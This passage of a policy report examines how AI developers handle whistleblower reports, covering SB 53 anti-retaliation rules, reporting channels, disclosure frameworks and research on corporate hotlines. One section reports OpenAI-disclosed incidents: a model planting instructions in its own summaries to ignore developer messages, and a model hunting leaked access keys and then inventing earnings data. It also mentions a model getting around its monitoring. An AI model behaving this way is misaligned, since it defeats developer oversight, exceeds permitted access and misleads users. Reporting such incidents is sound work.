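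Such a reviewer could notice that a Risk Report omitted a test. Discovering that a test described in the report had never taken place would be much harder, because the reviewer would need to see logs and talk to staff. An outside recipient of anonymous reports would need the same access, and the power to keep asking after an unhelpful answer. Anthropic has not given its external reviewers a role in handling noncompliance reports.

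Since each recipient has a serious weakness, it makes sense to send a report to two people who do not depend on each other, one who can act on it and another who can see whether the first did. Anthropic comes fairly close to this with a case manager, an RSO and a board that hears about every report each quarter. OpenAI has a case manager but lets that team decide whether to tell anyone above it about a safety concern.

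Additional recipients make the reporter easier to identify. If each reader has an independent 10% chance of recognizing her, the chance that at least one of three readers does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A company can reduce this risk by at first giving the second recipient only a summary with the date, the rule at issue and the investigator's name. If that recipient is a director, the summary is enough for them to ask later what happened.

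### Reporting what a model did

OpenAI has separate procedures for safety reports about a model's behavior. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to meet SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, lists "employee escalation" among the ways OpenAI may learn of an AI safety incident, along with automated monitoring, user feedback, regulators and the press. An incident response plan then sets out how staff assess the severity and which teams to notify.

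This procedure includes an investigation, unlike the review of an AI Safety Concern. Response teams look for the root cause, scope and impact of the incident, contain it if necessary, and work out whether the law requires OpenAI to report it. An employee who saw a model get around its monitoring is therefore better off describing it as a possible safety incident, even if she reports it through the Integrity Line. If she describes it only as a weakness in the monitoring, OpenAI may review her report without investigating.

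The reference to employee escalation is brief and describes only how incidents are discovered, so it would be a weak basis for arguing that OpenAI violated SB 53 by mishandling a particular employee's report.

In September 2026 the company added a procedure for deciding which incidents to publish. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers how it tracks, investigates and discloses cases of misalignment, meaning that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any employee may flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams, which then put it on one of three tracks:

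| Track | When OpenAI says it will publish |
| --- | --- |
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Later; OpenAI may issue an initial notice first |

Security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details, but these dates are still stricter than those in the Raising Concerns Policy. Twelve business days from a Monday is 16 calendar days, so the public could read about a model's misbehavior two weeks before someone who filed a Misconduct report was due an update.

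OpenAI published six cases with the framework. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own summaries of earlier work, including some to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, a model searched public code repositories for leaked access keys, then made up earnings data when it could not get the real figures. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no framework with explicit disclosure standards.

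OpenAI says it observed the behavior in these cases in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about eleven months before publication. If both are right, OpenAI noticed that incident more than four months after it happened. Employees who know where to flag strange behavior might shorten that part of the delay, which a publication deadline cannot do.

The framework also has something close to an appeal. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident can take the matter to senior leadership if her colleagues overrule her. The Raising Concerns Policy has no equivalent for someone whose safety concern Compliance has closed. Senior leaders are not independent, since they may not want the publicity, but they would at least have to consider an objection that a lower-level team had dismissed.

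Fried and Sabin do not mention an anonymous way to flag a case under the framework. An employee who argues for disclosure, loses and then appeals would find it difficult to stay anonymous anyway, because she has usually made her view known to everyone involved. Someone who wants to stay anonymous can use the Integrity Line, since unsafe model behavior counts as an AI Safety Concern. Her report would go to Compliance first, and she should ask the team to pass it on for possible publication, because the Raising Concerns Policy does not guarantee that they will.

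The engineer's complaint about the missing test does not fit this framework, because nothing suggests that the model misbehaved. If someone had run the test and found that the model concealed its mistakes, she could flag the result for publication. But her complaint is that people at the company failed to run it, and OpenAI has set no deadline for telling the public about such failures.

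## Protection against retaliation

An anonymous channel protects an engineer who reports noncompliance by hiding her identity. If the company finds out who she is and punishes her, employment law gives her a remedy, but having reported anonymously can make her case harder to win.

An employee who claims retaliation has to show that she was punished because of her report. This is harder if she reported anonymously, because the company can say that nobody knew who wrote the report and that her manager dismissed her for another reason, such as missing deadlines. She can probably prove that she is the author, because only the author has the password to the report's mailbox. She may also have to show that her manager knew or had guessed that she wrote it. Her evidence could be a message asking who had gone to Compliance, or performance reviews that turned bad the week after she filed.

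An anonymous reporter who notices signs of retaliation could tell the company that she made the report. The company could then no longer deny knowing this, so she could more easily connect any later punishment to the report. Identifying herself would not help with anything her manager had already done, and she could not take back the disclosure, so she should see a lawyer first.

### The remedies in SB 53

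Under section 1107.1(a), a frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for disclosing a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 if she has reasonable cause to believe that her information shows such a danger or violation. The developer also may not adopt a policy or sign a contract that prevents the disclosure. The protection covers disclosures to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section does not list journalists, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent.

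The list may not cover every report made through the anonymous channel, because a compliance officer who receives a report and can investigate it may not be a covered employee. Anthropic's RSO almost certainly is one. A court would probably also include a compliance officer who handles safety reports, because otherwise the Act would require a channel without protecting its users from retaliation. The legislature could have removed the doubt by adding the channel to the list.

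If the engineer sues, SB 53 divides the burden of proof into two steps:

1. She must show that her report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the dismissal. It need not be the main reason.
2. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

Suppose she did miss two deadlines, but her manager had also written to a colleague that she was the one who went to Compliance. That message would probably be enough for the first step. The company would then have to show that it would have fired her for the deadlines alone. If three colleagues missed as many deadlines and kept their jobs, the company would probably be unable to show this.

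The second step matters because an employer can nearly always offer another explanation. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost nobody could prove whether OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026 was retaliation. SB 53 does not remove this difficulty, since an employee still has to get past the first step, but after that a plausible explanation from the employer is not enough.

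Before the trial, the court must grant appropriate temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the section, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The order might require the company to take the engineer back while the case continues, though the company could still discipline her for something unrelated. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her attorney's fees, which is important because few engineers can afford a long lawsuit against a frontier developer. The section does not mention damages, but it leaves remedies under other laws in place, and the Institute for Law & AI expects that a successful retaliation suit would result in damages.

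### An honest report without reasonable cause

SB 53 lets any covered employee use the channel if she reports in good faith, but protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause. The engineer probably meets both standards, because she looked for the test results and could not find them. She could have reasonable cause even if she turns out to be wrong.

Suppose a colleague on the safety team sees a joke in a chat about skipping the test and takes it seriously. He files an anonymous report that night without checking the team's results folder, where he would have found the result of the test, which the company had run. His report mentions the joke, which only five people saw. Within a week, his manager guesses that he wrote the report and takes him off the project.

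He was entitled to use the channel because he honestly believed that the company had broken its framework. But a court could easily find that a reasonable person in his position would have opened the folder first. He would then have no claim under section 1107.1(a), and California's general whistleblower law applies the same standard. He could still argue that the Act requires a "reasonable" reporting process and that a process is not reasonable if the company may punish people for using it, but no provision clearly says so.

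Reasonable cause is a sensible test for accusations made to outsiders, because even false ones can damage a company. It makes less sense for an internal report that an investigator can close in ten minutes. California could fix this by protecting every report made through the channel in good faith. Deliberate lies would still be unprotected.

Until then, staff should check what they can before they report, and keep a note of what they found. These checks strengthen their legal position, but the company may log their searches, which could help identify them.

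### Other employees and contractors

Many of a developer's staff may not be covered employees under SB 53. Those who aren't have to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of the law, whether to a government agency or inside the company. SB 53 expressly preserves this right. A software engineer outside the safety team can therefore report that the company skipped a test it had promised in its SB 53 framework, because skipping it is illegal. If the engineer reports a catastrophic danger that involves no violation, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects him.

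Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer from retaliating against an employee because it believes the employee made a disclosure. This helps anonymous reporters because it covers retaliation based on a manager's guess. Section 1107.1 has no such wording, so someone whom a manager wrongly blames for a colleague's report would have a better claim under Section 1102.5.

| Person reporting | Violation of SB 53 | Catastrophic danger without a violation |
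| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered employee with reasonable cause | Sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 |
| Covered employee with good faith only | Access to the channel, but no clear protection | Access to the channel, but no clear protection |
| Other employee with reasonable cause | Section 1102.5 | None |
| Contractor | None, unless a court treats them as an employee | None, unless a court treats them as a covered employee |

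The state's civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation is unlikely to deter anyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, risked losing almost $2 million in equity, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The maximum penalty is about 0.5% of that. A developer that wants to get rid of a critic has much more reason to worry about damages and bad publicity.

Contractors have neither protection. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee. That argument would be much harder for an outside firm that tests models. The developer also doesn't need to dismiss an outside tester, because it can withdraw their access to the model.

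### What a company's promise is worth

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to retaliate against people who raise concerns. AIWI warns that such policies create no enforceable rights unless they explicitly grant those rights and the employment contract does not disclaim them. US technology companies usually employ people at will, meaning either side can end the job at any time for any lawful reason. A standard at-will clause may therefore make a policy's promise unenforceable.

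Anthropic's December 2025 policy describes internal reports of RSP noncompliance as legally protected from retaliation, but AIWI could not tell which law this relied on. The doubt is reasonable because breaking the voluntary RSP is not in itself illegal. A reporter could ask a judge to enforce what the company told its staff, but she might not win.

A developer's promise not to retaliate still has some value, because a compliance officer can cite it when a manager wants to punish someone for reporting, and breaking it publicly would be embarrassing. A developer that wanted staff to rely on its promise could write it into their employment contracts. It could also put it in its SB 53 framework, where a breach could bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

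A company can also retaliate through equity. Staff at a privately held developer often depend on company-organized sales to turn their shares into cash, so the company could punish someone by excluding them from the next sale. A court might consider the value of private shares too speculative to compensate. Before filing a report, an employee should check their equity agreement for clawback terms, which let the company take shares back.

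### *Digital Realty v. Somers*

People often cite a 2018 Supreme Court case as a reason not to report internally. Somers, an employee of the property company Digital Realty, complained to the company that a supervisor had removed internal controls in violation of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. He said the company fired him for complaining.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports, but employees who want to sue must first complain to the Labor Department within 180 days (Cooley, 2018). Somers missed that deadline, according to Goodwin's *U.S. Supreme Court Restricts Reach of Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018). Seven months after the alleged retaliation, he instead sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which gives employees up to six years and requires no prior complaint.

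On 21 February 2018 the court ruled against Somers. Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported a securities violation to the SEC, and he had reported only to his employer. The law firm Morrison & Foerster pointed out that this excludes most whistleblower reports.

The ruling does not affect SB 53 or section 1102.5, both of which protect internal reports. It matters to the engineer only if her concern involves securities law. A skipped test usually won't, but it could if the company told investors that it had run the test. In that case, Dodd-Frank does not protect her if she reports only through the company's channel. According to the National Law Review, if she goes to the SEC first and then reports internally, Dodd-Frank also covers retaliation for the internal report, even if the company never learns about the SEC report. At a listed developer, she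 could also use Sarbanes-Oxley if she met the 180-day deadline.

*Internal Whistleblowers Make up Over 90% of Corporate Retaliation Cases* (Schweller, 2024) quotes Allison Herren Lee, a former SEC commissioner, as saying the decision created a "perverse incentive" to sidestep a company's own efforts to fix its problems. Lee now works for a whistleblower law firm, but the incentive she describes is real, because a careful lawyer would tell an employee with a securities concern to write to the SEC before using the company's channel.

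### Do internal reporters face more retaliation?

In December 2025, AIWI wrote that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. By comparison, 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had done so in 2021, so reporting internally seems to be riskier.

The 95% does not appear to come from the SEC. It matches a result in *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues, which covers published decisions from 2010 to 2018 in retaliation cases under Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank. In 19 of these cases, the retaliation was found to be illegal. Eighteen of the 19 whistleblowers, or 95%, had reported only internally, and the other had also reported externally. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to almost 100%.

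A larger set of 102 cases is more useful. It includes every case where the record showed how the person had reported, whether or not the person won. The alleged retaliation was for an internal report alone in 91% of these cases, for a report to the government alone in 5%, and for both in 4%. So 95% had reported internally at some point, which is a better figure to compare with the 75% because every successful SEC whistleblower also reported externally.

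Kohn and colleagues conclude that internal reporters face "higher rates of retaliation", but their data cannot show this. Calculating those rates requires knowing how many people reported each way without suffering retaliation, and those people do not appear in court decisions. If 95% of whistleblowers report internally and both routes are equally risky, 95% of retaliation cases will involve internal reporters.

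Let *s* be the share of whistleblowers who report internally, whether or not they also report externally. If this group accounts for 95% of retaliation cases, its risk of retaliation relative to that of people who report only externally is (0.95 / 0.05) ÷ (*s* / (1 − *s*)).

| Share who report internally (*s*) | Implied risk, compared with reporting only externally |
| --- | --- |
| 75% | 6.3 times as high |
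| 90% | 2.1 times as high |
| 95% | The same |
| 98% | 0.4 times as high |

The 75% figure is too low to use as *s* in the formula because it excludes everyone who stopped after reporting internally. Using it would make internal reporting look very dangerous. Nobody knows how much higher the real *s* is, so the true relative risk could be well above 1 or below it.

The cases are also a selected group. People whose employer fixed the problem and thanked them had no reason to sue, and cases that ended in a settlement or private arbitration may never have produced a published decision. Someone who reports anonymously to the SEC may avoid retaliation because the employer never learns of the report. Kohn and colleagues think this has probably helped external whistleblowers. If so, this supports anonymity as much as external reporting. Their summary does not separate anonymous internal reports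 from signed ones, so it provides little evidence about the risk of using a line like OpenAI's.

In the data, most people who went to court over retaliation had reported only internally, so a law that excludes internal reporters leaves out most of the people who need it. That is a good argument for the change Kohn and colleagues want in Dodd-Frank, whether or not internal reporting turns out to be riskier than external reporting, but a much weaker one for telling an individual employee to avoid the company's channel.

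### Reporting inside or outside the company

The National Whistleblower Center, which Kohn chairs, gives roughly the same advice. It makes the most sense when senior executives already know about the problem and benefit from it, because they would learn little from an internal report except that someone had noticed.

For many AI safety concerns, reporting outside the company may achieve less than reporting internally, since a company can postpone its own launch the same day. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a catastrophic risk if nobody has broken the law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, lacks clear power to make a company change its behavior.

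Reporting outside the company is not clearly more private, either. SB 53 requires anonymity for the internal channel but not for reports to the attorney general. The law exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, but the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

AIWI suggests asking whether senior management is likely to be unaware of the problem and how the company has treated others who spoke up. It also recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising anything serious. Case-by-case advice like this is better than a general rule. If the launch is ten days away and the engineer thinks someone forgot the test, she should probably talk to a lawyer briefly and then use the channel. If she has evidence that executives knew the test was missing and told the public otherwise, she should probably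 report to the attorney general first.

### Proposals in Congress

No federal law specifically protects private-sector employees who report AI dangers. Senator Grassley introduced a bill to change that in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports of three things:

- a violation of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI;
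- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

The bill has no threshold of 50 deaths. It would protect internal reports as well as reports to regulators and Congress, and the employee would need only a reasonable belief. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation including legal costs. Companies could not use contracts to waive these rights or force disputes into arbitration. The bill would not require anyone to provide a reporting channel.

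The proposal would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added contractors, but the original text already includes them. They correctly note that the proposal excludes unpaid researchers who test models, since it applies only to people the company pays.

They identify two other gaps. The bill would make a nondisclosure agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower but would not punish a company for imposing one, whereas an SEC rule does. People who don't know that an agreement is unenforceable may obey it. SB 53 is stronger here, at least for covered employees, because it forbids the developer to enter into such a contract. The bill also does not expressly list taking back equity as retaliation. Its ban on discrimination in "post-employment" terms might cover that, but a court would have to decide.

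Under the bill, an employee may also lose a claim by missing a required step, as Somers did. The bill would require employees to complain to the Labor Department before suing, under procedures borrowed from the aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days to file a complaint. The bill's six-year limit for lawsuits might not help someone who missed that deadline.

In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed that the bill had not progressed since the Senate referred it to committee on the day it was introduced. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower protections. Any bill that has not passed by the time this Congress ends in January 2027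 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Federal legislation could also leave the engineer worse off. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing its protections, section 1102.5 would probably survive, because it is a general employment law. But that section protects reports of illegal conduct, and without SB 53, skipping a test the company had promised might no longer be illegal.

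## What developers publish about their channels

An engineer considering a job at an AI developer can't inspect its reporting channel before she joins. To judge whether she could safely report a problem there, she has to rely on what the company publishes about its rules and about what happened to earlier reports. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules that answer some of her questions, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish much less.

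Outsiders can also find weaknesses in a policy once it is public. AIWI could criticize OpenAI's policy in detail only because OpenAI had released it.

### The campaign for publication

In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies. More than 30 organizations and experts supported it, including Transparency International and Lawrence Lessig, the Right to Warn group's lawyer. OpenAI was then the only frontier developer with a public policy. The campaign page, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Companies*, describes three levels of openness:

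- At Level 0, a company says that it has a policy, gives contact details and promises in general terms not to retaliate.
- At Level 1, it publishes the policy itself, including who can report, what they can report, and how and when the company investigates.
- At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the channel works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, the share that were anonymous, and whether staff know about the channel and trust it.

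AIWI wants every developer to reach at least Level 1. The levels measure openness, not quality, so a company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show widespread retaliation. AIWI also applies the levels rather generously. Its description of Level 1 includes an appeal process and a clear statement that the policy gives staff enforceable rights. OpenAI's policy has neither, but AIWI still put the company at Level 1.

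The engineer would learn more from Level 2, though the figures can be hard to interpret. If one developer receives 40 reports in a year and another of the same size receives four, the second may have fewer problems, or its staff may not trust the channel. An anonymous staff survey could help her tell which. Small numbers also create a privacy problem. If a company announces that it received one anonymous report last quarter and upheld it, a manager who already suspects someone of sending it may become more certain. Annual totals would reduce this risk.

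AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. According to AIWI, none of the major AI developers published any when the campaign began.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has the most information on the policies that developers keep private. For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), it emailed 34 questions to eight companies on 13 October 2025 and asked for answers by the end of the month. Sixteen of the questions were about whistleblowing, and most were multiple choice. Five companies replied, but Z.ai, a Chinese developer, skipped the whistleblowing questions, and Anthropic left several of them blank.

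These are the companies' own answers, and the institute says it cannot verify them. The institute is also not neutral about publication, because it supports AIWI's campaign and AIWI helped with its research on whistleblowing policies.

The table gives the institute's record of the answers from November 2025. An asterisk marks an answer that a later policy has overtaken.

| Question | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
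| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who oversees the channel? | Board or audit committee, Compliance/Legal, HR | Compliance/Legal | No answer* | Board or audit committee, Compliance/Legal, HR |
| Who can receive a report? | Board, compliance or risk officer, Legal, HR, an outside party, authorities | Manager, Legal, HR, authorities | No answer* | The same as OpenAI, plus a dedicated ethics officer |
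| Is anonymity available? | Yes, with technical protections | Yes, but the policy specifies no technical protections | Yes, with technical protections | Yes, with technical protections |
| What are the deadlines? | None* | None | No answer | Acknowledgement in 7 days, updates in 30, outcome in 90 |
| Does the policy protect disclosure outside the company? | Fully | Only to a competent regulator | Fully | Fully |

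Anthropic's current policy fills in its first two blanks by stating that its compliance team manages cases and that the RSO or another senior leader receives the reports. OpenAI changed its answer on deadlines in the institute's next survey, sent out in April 2026, saying that it acknowledges reports within seven days and gives updates within 30. That is accurate for Misconduct, but OpenAI's policy sets no deadlines for AI Safety Concerns, a difference the multiple-choice answer does not show.

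OpenAI's answer on outside disclosure also seems to overstate its protections. The question covered journalists and civil-society groups as well as regulators, and OpenAI chose the option for full protection. But its note cited only its protection for disclosures to agencies that enforce laws or regulations. In another answer, it said its confidentiality clauses could affect some forms of public disclosure. An employee who read only the first answer might wrongly conclude that she could safely talk to a journalist.

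Google's answer on deadlines is the strongest of the four. Google said staff can also go to the company's leadership or to regulators if it misses a deadline. If Google's answer is accurate, someone who reports a skipped test there should get an outcome within 90 days, which OpenAI does not promise for any report. A recruit can't check this because Google has not published the policy that contains the promise.

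### How much the scores mean

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) scores whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. Anthropic averages 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. All nine companies in the index score zero for measuring how well their channels work and for having an outside body certify them.

Google's 5.6 is surprisingly high for a policy that outsiders can't read. The institute lists only the company survey as its source for that score. But AIWI cites a comparison of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three.

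Anthropic's results suggest that relying on survey answers can reward secrecy. In 2025 Anthropic kept its policy private, told the institute that it fully protected outside disclosure, and scored 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media. In 2026 the institute read Anthropic's published policy and gave the company 0. Google, which still had not published its policy, kept its 10. In 2025 Anthropic may have been describing a broader internal whistleblowing policy, which it says covers violations of law and company rules and which remains private. Even so, its score on this criterion fell after it published a policy, although the institute wants to encourage publication.

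A few scores also look like mistakes. OpenAI gets 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although its investigators can question anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line. Changing that score to 10 would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google's. Google gets 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, even though it had told the institute that it does so. The order of the top three therefore means very little, but the gap between them and xAI is too large for such mistakes to explain.

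### Developers that keep their policies private

Google told the institute in 2025 that its whistleblowing policy was public and linked to its code of conduct. The institute did not accept this, which seems right because Google also said that several internal policies deal with whistleblowing. The code lists ways to raise concerns, includes a promise of no retaliation, and covers the extended workforce as well as employees. Google reported no changes in 2026.

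Fortune (2025) reports that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress. Answering a survey is better than disclosing nothing, but an employee whose report goes unanswered for six months would find it hard to hold Google to an option it selected in a questionnaire.

Meta answered the survey for the first time in 2026. It has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, which it gives to staff and summarizes in its public code of conduct. It also links publicly to an integrity line, on the same EQS domain as OpenAI's. Meta said it was developing a further procedure for two kinds of report:

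- noncompliance with its safety framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework;
- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

Meta's second procedure closely follows the wording of SB 53. Staff will be able to report anonymously, and all reports will ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. If the engineer's complaint were about a decision by the Chief AI Officer, that officer would apparently receive it. If Meta exceeds SB 53's computing threshold, the law has required it to accept anonymous reports since January 2026, months before it described this procedure as unfinished. Its existing integrity line may already meet the requirement.

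A recruit would probably care more about how Meta treated a former employee than about these plans. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, published a critical memoir, and Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting it or disparaging the company. She could owe $50,000 for each breach. The institute reasonably argues that enforcing a non-disparagement agreement undermines Meta's written protections, although the case is not about an internal safety report.

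xAI's answers changed a great deal during 2025. In the institute's previous survey, xAI said that it did not accept anonymous reports and that management had to approve an investigation before it began. By November it accepted anonymous reports and said its investigators could act independently, even in cases involving senior management. But its stated scope had narrowed. The earlier answer covered credible safety concerns, pressure to compromise safety standards, and misleading claims about AI capabilities, while the November answer listed only violations of law. xAI did not respond in 2026, so it is unclear whether someone there could report a rushed but legal launch.

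The index does not grade Microsoft or Amazon, but it names Microsoft among the large companies that are open about their whistleblowing systems, including by publishing annual statistics. The engineer would learn little about AI safety reports from company-wide totals unless Microsoft counted those reports separately. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires both companies, because they are publicly listed, to accept anonymous complaints about accounting.

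### Reasons for keeping a policy private

Companies have given few reasons for keeping their policies secret. In 2025, xAI explained that its policy "Only applies to xAI employees". That is a poor reason, because people deciding whether to work there also need to know the rules. Meta pointed out that its staff can read the full policy and the public can read a summary. Staff access answers the concern that employees don't know their rights, but a summary can leave out exceptions and deadlines.

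An Anthropic employee made a better case against publishing while the company's policy was still private. They argued that releasing the document would matter little compared with whether the company followed it. Preparing internal documents for release also takes time, and critics may attack a company based on a misreading.

These drawbacks are small. A reporting policy is usually a few pages long, and AIWI points out that it contains no trade secrets. If lawyers need weeks to prepare one for publication, staff have probably been relying on a confusing document. Publishing a policy doesn't prove that a company follows it, which is a reason to publish results as well. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists publishing the policy on a company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture.

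AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an AI company had sent the organization a cease-and-desist letter about the campaign, although AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the launch. Koch would not name the company because AIWI was still trying to work with it. The Information also reported the letter without naming the sender.

Koch did not explain what legal claim the company made. The company may have objected only to how AIWI contacted its employees, which would be a narrower complaint than opposing publication. Because the company is anonymous, recruits can't use the letter to work out which developer to avoid.

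### Who could check a channel from outside

If a company doesn't publish its policy, its staff can at least learn what the law guarantees them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes the Californian and EU rules for people who work at AI developers, including the whistleblower protections. Checking whether a company follows its own procedure requires internal access.

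In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

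Evaluators with the same access as an employee probably couldn't read case files, because ordinary employees can't read reports about their colleagues. But they could ask staff whether they know how to file a report. With the company's permission, they could also file a test report about a fictitious missing evaluation, then record how long the company took to reply and whether anyone tried to identify the author. This would test the promises that matter most to anonymous reporters without exposing a real reporter.

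The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 might also examine a channel, and the outside reviewer of Anthropic's procedures could do so sooner.

California's attorney general will publish an annual report from January 2027, but it will be less useful because it leaves out internal reports. A rise in reports to the state could mean that internal channels are failing or that more employees have learned about the law. To tell these apart, the state would need to ask each person who contacts it whether they had first reported internally and what the company did.

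## What research on company hotlines has found

The leading AI developers publish almost nothing about how their reporting channels perform, so the best evidence comes from other industries. Companies that receive more internal reports tend to have slightly fewer lawsuits afterwards, and most large companies answer the reports they get. But about one in five large companies has a hotline fault that hinders reporters, and companies confirm anonymous reports less often than signed ones.

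### Report volume and later lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, tested whether a high number of reports is a sign of trouble or of trust. Their data came from NAVEX, which also supplies Anthropic's platform, and covered nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and fines, and the amounts were lower, which is the opposite of what would be expected if reports were mainly a sign of trouble.

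The effect on the number of lawsuits is small. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the two researchers summarized an earlier version of the study. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's hotline use was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%. For a company that would otherwise have 20 lawsuits pending, 3.9% is less than one lawsuit. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives one-year effects of 3.8% and 9.1%, so the estimates seem to have changed slightly between versions.

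This is a correlation, and a well-run company might both promote its hotline and give people fewer reasons to sue. Consistent with that, the companies that used their hotlines most were more profitable, and those with weaker corporate governance used theirs less. The researchers controlled for related variables, but nobody can fully control for how honest a company's managers are.

The research also found no evidence that companies with busier hotlines had more reports made to regulators. This should reassure AI developers that worry about encouraging complaints.

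### Testing hotlines by using them

For *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes (2018) contacted company hotlines himself. He drew a random sample of 250 large and medium-sized listed US companies and sent them four inquiries, about possible bribery, financial manipulation, harassment and discrimination. He sent the inquiries in random order over two months, through web forms or email, and checked for replies about two weeks after each one.

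A researcher found at least one obstacle to reporting at 20% of the companies whose hotlines he could test. Some web links led to an error page or to the company's home page, and some phone lines did not work. One hotline described as anonymous accepted email only from company accounts. At another company, the employee who answered the phone told him he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take an anonymous report.

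Once an inquiry got through, more than 90% of companies responded in time. This is good evidence against the view that hotlines exist only for show, but weaker evidence that companies investigate properly, because Soltes saw only their replies. Harvard's lawyers worried about liability for false reports, so he wrote the inquiries as requests for advice about something that might happen, and he did not answer follow-up questions.

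The replies also show how much the response to a report can depend on who reads it. One inquiry said that a city council member wanted to use the company's parking lot for his child's school and might later vote on zoning decisions affecting the company. Of the 46 companies that gave a definite answer without asking for more information, 52% said yes and 47% said no. Another inquiry described a department holding back invoices. One company called this "a form of financial fraud", while another saw nothing wrong as long as the accounts recorded the expense. Of the replies signed by a named person, 18% treated the invoices as serious, compared with 4% of unsigned replies.

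Thirteen percent of the companies discouraged anonymity, usually by urging reporters to identify themselves. Companies with more regulatory violations in the previous three years were more likely to do this. Broken hotlines, however, were more common at companies with fewer predicted weaknesses in their financial controls. Soltes suggests that fewer people may use the hotline at such companies. A fault can easily last for years if nobody tries to report anything.

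A working hotline is also useless if nobody acts on the reports. Soltes quotes a manager at ADT, a security company, who wrote that its hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year but that nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. In one case, at least seven calls over two years had pointed to the same scheme, which cost ADT more than $100,000. The manager thought that properly investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

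Hotlines can succeed even when a report is about a company's top executives. The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025) says a tip at the chemicals company Chemours led to the departure of the chief executive and the chief financial officer. The company later said its review had found no material misstatement in its accounts, so an investigator who looked only for false accounts might have closed the case.

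### Industry benchmarks

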